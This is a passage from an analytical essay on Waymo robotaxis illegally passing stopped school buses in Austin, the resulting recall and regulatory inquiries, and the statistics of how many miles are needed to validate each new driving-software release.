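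By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars and asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email by Topka (2025). When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). He also said the company's behaviour "should be better". His statistic could be correct without showing how the cars behaved around school buses. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, Austin's 19 passes would add an average of 0.019 injuries to a record with 183 injury crashes, an increase too small to notice.

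A useful failure rate would be the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus, but neither Waymo nor the regulators have published the second number. Without it, nobody can tell whether the cars did worse than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

After the correction, CBT News reported the school district's complaint of a further violation on 1 December. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote assistant a message asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This failure did not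 come from the fault that Waymo had described in the recall. The children's safety depended on both the car and its remote assistant, just as the safety of Flight 447 depended on both its probes and its crew.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had been adequate. Reuters reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

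### Old miles and new software

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, the month before the faulty release, but no one could have learned from those miles how the new release would behave at a school bus. The features that made the cars yield to buses had not caused this problem until another part of the software changed, so testing only the changed part might have missed it.

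Pan and colleagues would treat each release as a repair that calls for new tests, but Waymo combines the miles from all releases. Waymo argues that separating the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to draw firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It relies on checks before each release, including simulations. In one earlier study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can rerun such tests on every new release, but the tests cover only situations that somebody has thought to include. Waymo's checks did not prevent the August release from being used on the road.

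How much a change to the car or its software weakens the earlier evidence on crash rates depends on what changed. A new passenger screen should hardly affect the crash rate, but a new method of predicting what other drivers will do could affect every journey. Waymo is moving to a sixth generation of its driving system and to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, so its sensors and brakes will change along with its code. After a large change, the earlier record is a reason to expect good results, but data from new driving is needed to confirm this.

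A new software release can be tested quickly for serious-injury crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without one would show with 95 percent confidence that the release has a lower rate. The fleet can drive that far in less than four weeks. At the same pace, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would take about 69 weeks. If Waymo replaced its software every eight weeks, the fleet would have to drive 34 million miles a week, more than eight times its stated pace, to complete their test on a single release.
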